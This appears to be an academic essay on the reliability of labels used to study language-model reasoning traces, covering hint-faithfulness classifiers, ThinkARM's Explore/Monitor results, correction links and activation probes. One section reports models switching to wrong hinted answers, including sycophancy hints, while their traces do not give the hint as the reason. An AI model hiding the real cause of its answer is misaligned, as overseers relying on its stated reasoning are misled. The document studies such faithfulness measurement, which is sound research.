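A few clear cases are enough to show that a behaviour occurs. If half of a coder's backtracking labels are wrong, 20 labelled segments will contain about ten real cases, and a person can find them by reading. It is harder to show that a behaviour is absent, because a coder that misses half of all cases has a 1 in 16 chance of missing every case in a sample that contains four. When Ramineni and colleagues found no overthinking in traces from GPT-OSS-120B, the strength of that result depended on how reliably their coder would have recognised overthinking in that model's much shorter traces.

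A level of agreement supports a comparison if coding errors could not plausibly have produced the gap. Huang and colleagues found nearly 30 points more verification in code generation than in bug fixing, with a kappa of only 0.57. Errors could have created that gap only if the coders misapplied the label far more often in one task than in the other. The kappa is therefore high enough to support the direction of the difference, although a different rule about failing tests could change its size.

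Claims that two models behave alike need better labels than claims that they differ, because random labelling errors make models look more similar. Lee and colleagues compared how often different models' traces contained each combination of two segment labels and the link between them. The divergence between two standard models (Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3) was 0.083, and the divergence between two reasoning models (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) was 0.010, where 0 means identical. Labelling errors probably lowered both values, but the same coders found a much larger difference between the standard models. The finding that the reasoning models resemble each other more than the standard models do therefore seems fairly safe, though how closely they resemble each other is less certain.

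A claim about a share is easier to get wrong than a comparison, because a labelling error too small to reverse the comparison still makes the share inaccurate. The share also depends on how the label is defined, for example on whether announcing a check counts as checking.

### One set of traces, three rates

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much a rate and a ranking can depend on the coder. Young gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Three automatic classifiers then judged whether the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint:

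- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces.
- A pipeline applied the same patterns, then had three language models vote on the traces that the patterns had missed. Its rate was 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave a rate of 69.7%.

With so many traces, the 95% confidence intervals for the last two rates are less than 2 percentage points wide, yet the rates differ by 13 points. The models' ranking also changed. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

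The main reason is that the classifiers used different definitions. In one of Young's examples, a trace includes the professor's suggestion of B, followed by an analysis of the chemistry that also arrives at B. The text patterns count this as an acknowledgement because the hint appears. Sonnet doesn't, because the trace presents the answer as the result of that analysis. Young calls the two standards "mention" and "dependence" and considers both defensible.

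The right standard depends on the claim. Mention is enough for finding traces where an outside suggestion was present, but dependence is better for judging whether a trace gives the real reason for its answer. In the chemistry example, the model had switched to the professor's answer, so the professor probably had more influence than the trace indicates. Calling both rates "faithfulness" is a validity problem that more careful coding wouldn't fix.

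Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. When two coders use a label at different rates, they must disagree on some cases, so kappa can't reach 1. The last column below gives the highest kappa the two rates allow, calculated from Young's counts.

| Type of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (such as a professor's opinion) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
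| Consistency (an earlier answer) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 0.91 |

For sycophancy hints, kappa is 0.06, which is about as high as it could be given how many traces each coder accepted. The pipeline accepted 1,095 of the 1,097 traces that Sonnet accepted, plus another 883. Two careful coders would produce this pattern if one used a broader definition than the other, so the low kappa is not evidence of careless coding.

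For the other hints, kappa falls well below its limit. Across all types, Sonnet alone accepted 722 traces. A stricter definition can't explain those, because any trace that gives a hint as the reason for its answer must refer to that hint in some way. In one example, Sonnet counted the words "expected format" as a reference to the metadata. Either the pipeline missed an indirect reference or Sonnet wrongly counted the phrase as one, and Young has no human labels to show which.

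Young writes that the choice of classifier barely matters for grader hints, where the rates are only 2.9 points apart. This is true of the overall rate, but the classifiers disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 traces. The pipeline labelled 548 traces as lacking an acknowledgement and Sonnet labelled 631, with only 318 in common. A researcher who wanted to study those traces would get quite a different set from each classifier.

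Young's results for the text patterns alone are also inconsistent. They average 74.4% in his breakdown by model but about 82% in his breakdown by type of hint, so it is unclear whether the three voting models added about 8 points to the pipeline's rate or less than 1 point.

Part of the ranking holds under all three classifiers. Seed-1.6-Flash always came last, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale came first or second, at least 50 points ahead of it. The order in between is much less certain, since the pipeline's third, fourth and fifth models are within 1.3 points of one another. Each model's overall rate also depends on which hints changed its answers. If Qwen3.5-27B changed its answers unusually often in response to sycophancy hints, it would score high under the pipeline and low under Sonnet, even if its traces were typical for each hint. Ranking the models separately for each type of hint would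 avoid this problem.

Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. A range is better than a single number, but readers could take it to mean that the true rate lies somewhere in between. Reporting one rate for mention and another for dependence would be clearer.

### Exploring, monitoring and right answers

In ThinkARM, the strongest positive predictor of a correct answer was the number of moves from Explore to Monitor. Monitor sentences such as "Wait." are short, so Monitor makes up nearly 6% of the sentences in the reference set but only 0.9% to 2.1% of the tokens in the full reasoning traces that Li and colleagues analysed.

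GPT-5's pooled kappa of 0.83 is almost no evidence that it labelled Monitor sentences reliably, because the pooled kappa would still have been about 0.78 if GPT-5 had mislabelled all 445 of them. The kappa for Monitor alone, 0.76, is more useful, but it doesn't show which other codes GPT-5 confused with Monitor.

Moves from Explore to Monitor predicted correct answers and moves from Explore to Verify predicted wrong ones, so the finding depends on the boundary between Monitor and Verify. At that boundary, GPT-5 mostly mislabelled Monitor sentences as Verify. GPT-4.1 did the opposite, labelling 64 Verify sentences as Monitor and only 6 Monitor sentences as Verify. Relabelling the same 500 traces with GPT-4.1 and repeating the regression would be a cheap test of the finding. If the two kinds of move still predicted opposite results, confusion between the two codes would be unlikely to explain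 it.

Punctuation may matter as well, because "Wait." counts as Monitor only when it stands alone. For example, "Maybe factoring works. Wait. x has to be even." contains a move from Explore to Monitor, but "Maybe factoring works. Wait, x has to be even." does not.

Even perfect labels would leave doubts about what the regression shows. The 500 traces came from five models, and the predictors didn't include the model or the problem. Hard problems could cause both long exploration and wrong answers, which would explain why a larger share of Explore predicts failure. If a more accurate model also writes "Hmm." more often, moves into Monitor will predict success whether or not they help. The regression also gave nonzero coefficients to 50 of more than 70 predictors, and Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals for them.

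Li and colleagues present this as a diagnostic case study, and the evidence is good enough to suggest an association worth testing. They also suggest that shaping such patterns could improve reasoning, which is a stronger claim. An experiment could test it by adding a short pause after a random half of a model's explorations, letting the model continue, and comparing how often it reaches the right answer with and without the pause.

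### ThinkARM findings that survive labelling errors

The claim that reasoning models explore more (at least 9% of tokens) than standard ones (under 3%) is much safer. In the reference set, GPT-5 wrongly labelled as Explore only 1.2% of the sentences that were not Explore. Its error rate on reasoning traces would have to be several times higher to create the gap. GPT-5's overall agreement with people was also similar in the two groups, with a kappa of 0.83 for reasoning models and 0.85 for standard ones. Separate agreement figures for Explore would be better evidence than these overall ones.

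A comparison within one model supports the same conclusion. Explore made up 11.6% of Qwen3-32B's tokens with its reasoning mode on and 1.0% with it off. Some of this difference is in how the model writes, since the guidebook defines Explore partly by tentative wording, but the claim that reasoning traces contain more exploratory text still holds.

ThinkARM also found that Verify becomes more common towards the end of a trace. A constant error rate would flatten that rise rather than create it. Li and colleagues defend the pattern by noting that GPT-5's two most frequent confusions affect only about 4.4% of the reference sentences. This defence is reasonable for a broad trend but not for a result about Monitor, because the same number of errors could change most of the Monitor labels.

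The results on efficient models vary in strength. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote an average of 1,131 tokens of Verify per trace, while L1, a version trained to keep to length limits, wrote 170. GPT-5 could make many labelling mistakes without reversing that difference. The evidence is weaker for the claim that Arora and Zanette's method largely preserves the original balance. Verify's share fell from 11.4% to 9.9%, and a modest rise in false positives could hide a larger drop. The reference labels include no text from these models, so GPT-5's error rates on them are unknown.

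### Corrections and errors that lead nowhere

Lee and colleagues provide evidence on whether checking helps by comparing steps within traces rather than between them. Where a model contradicted or corrected one of its own earlier steps, the original step was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84%. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20%, compared with 5% for the originals).

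Comparing a step with its own replacement controls for many differences between problems and between models. But language models supplied both the links that mark corrections and the judgements of correctness. If the coder is more likely to label a replacement as a correction when the new step is right, the measured improvement will be too large. Human coders could test this by marking contradictions between steps without judging which step is right.

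They also found that 79.6% of erroneous steps had no path to the final answer. This figure is sensitive to missing links. Suppose an error influences the answer through five links in a row, with no other route, and the coder has an independent 80% chance of finding each link. The coder will find all five only about a third of the time, and otherwise the error will appear to have no path to the answer. Real traces often have alternative routes, and false links can create spurious paths, so the size of the bias is hard to guess. Because the coder's F1 for links was only 0.646, it would be worth calculating the same percentage from the 31 traces that people labelled.

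### Labels for what happens inside a model

A probe trained to predict a code from a model's activations learns whatever distinguishes the labels in its training data, so its accuracy doesn't by itself show that the code names a real internal process. If a coder labels every span containing "formula" as recalling knowledge, a probe trained on those labels can learn to detect that word, and it will do well on new spans that the coder labels the same way. Consistent labelling mistakes like this can make a probe look better, although random ones usually make it look worse.

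For each of eight reasoning operations, *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* measures how often a probe gives a higher score to a span that GPT-5 labelled with that operation than to one it did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1. On Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.937 for the probe, 0.849 for a classifier that used only the words in the span, and 0.718 for one that used only the span's position in the trace. The probe also scored higher than both classifiers on the other two models.

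The probe still scored 0.919 in a further test on spans containing words typical of a different operation. When the study compared spans with similar wording but different labels, the results fit the operation better than the wording for all eight codes, but the difference was clear for only five. These tests make it unlikely that the probe relies on a few cue words.

GPT-5's labels may depend on word order and the surrounding text, which a classifier based on word counts ignores. A stronger baseline would be another language model that reads the same text and predicts GPT-5's labels. If it matched the probe's accuracy, there would be no reason to think that the activations contain more information about the operation than the text does.

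The spans where GPT-5 and people disagree are the most informative about what a probe has learned. In the study's human check, GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64 of 84 spans, and on 17 others most people agreed on a different label. A probe that matched the people's labels on such spans would have learned something beyond GPT-5's labelling patterns, while one that matched GPT-5's labels would probably have learned those patterns. Seventeen spans are too few to tell which a probe has learned, but collecting more would be easy.

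The study describes its labels as approximations of functions expressed in text, not as ground truth about hidden states. Its results suggest this caution is justified. The probe identified the operation almost as well in reasoning steps with a factual error as in matched steps without one (0.955 compared with 0.971), so it seems to detect what kind of step the text presents, whether or not the model carries it out correctly.

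Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* finds directions in a model's activations without labels, then uses GPT-5's labels to identify the ones associated with reflection. Removing the average reflection direction while the model writes reduces reflection and shortens the response, and strengthening it does the opposite. Labelling errors alone couldn't explain the change in length.

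This direction might still control phrases such as "let me double-check" rather than the checking itself. In the paper's main example, removing or strengthening the direction doesn't change the final answer. A better test would be to insert an error into the trace and measure whether removing the direction makes the model less likely to catch it.

The evidence from attention is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues hid earlier steps from the model on traces from QwQ-32B, and the resulting scores did not predict the links in the text significantly better than distance alone. They conclude that the causal dependencies between steps don't match the structure of the text.

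The mismatch between the labelled links and the effects of hiding steps may mean that a link labelled "infer" doesn't prove the model used the earlier step. But language models labelled the links in this comparison, and their errors would lower the match even if correct labels matched well. Hiding a step may also have little effect if the trace repeats its result elsewhere. The 31 hand-labelled traces come from a closely related model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and the human coders agreed closely on their links. Repeating the test on these traces would show how much of the mismatch comes from labelling errors.

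### When a noisy label is still useful

Despite these doubts, a label can be useful if it predicts something measured independently, even if it is not very accurate and does not name an internal process. Lee and colleagues, for example, coded whether a model's remarks about its earlier steps were positive, uncertain or negative. In mathematics and science traces, steps that received a positive remark were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for uncertain remarks and 45.6% for negative ones.

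A language model judged whether each step was correct, but it received only that step and the earlier steps linked to it, so it presumably didn't see the later remark. The results for arguments are more independent because the quality scores came from crowd workers who had rated equivalent arguments in another dataset. Positive remarks again went with better arguments. Labelling errors unrelated to the scores would have weakened this association, so the true association is probably stronger.

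This is enough to justify using negative remarks to choose steps for review. More than half of those steps would contain an error or build on an earlier error, compared with about a fifth of the steps with positive remarks. It doesn't establish what share of all remarks are negative, or that a negative remark reflects internal doubt in the model.

If the moves from Explore to Monitor that ThinkARM labels also predicted correct answers in new models and on new problems, a team could use them to choose among several answers without knowing what Monitor measures. Training a model to make more of these moves would be riskier, because it could learn to write "Hmm" more often without reasoning any differently.
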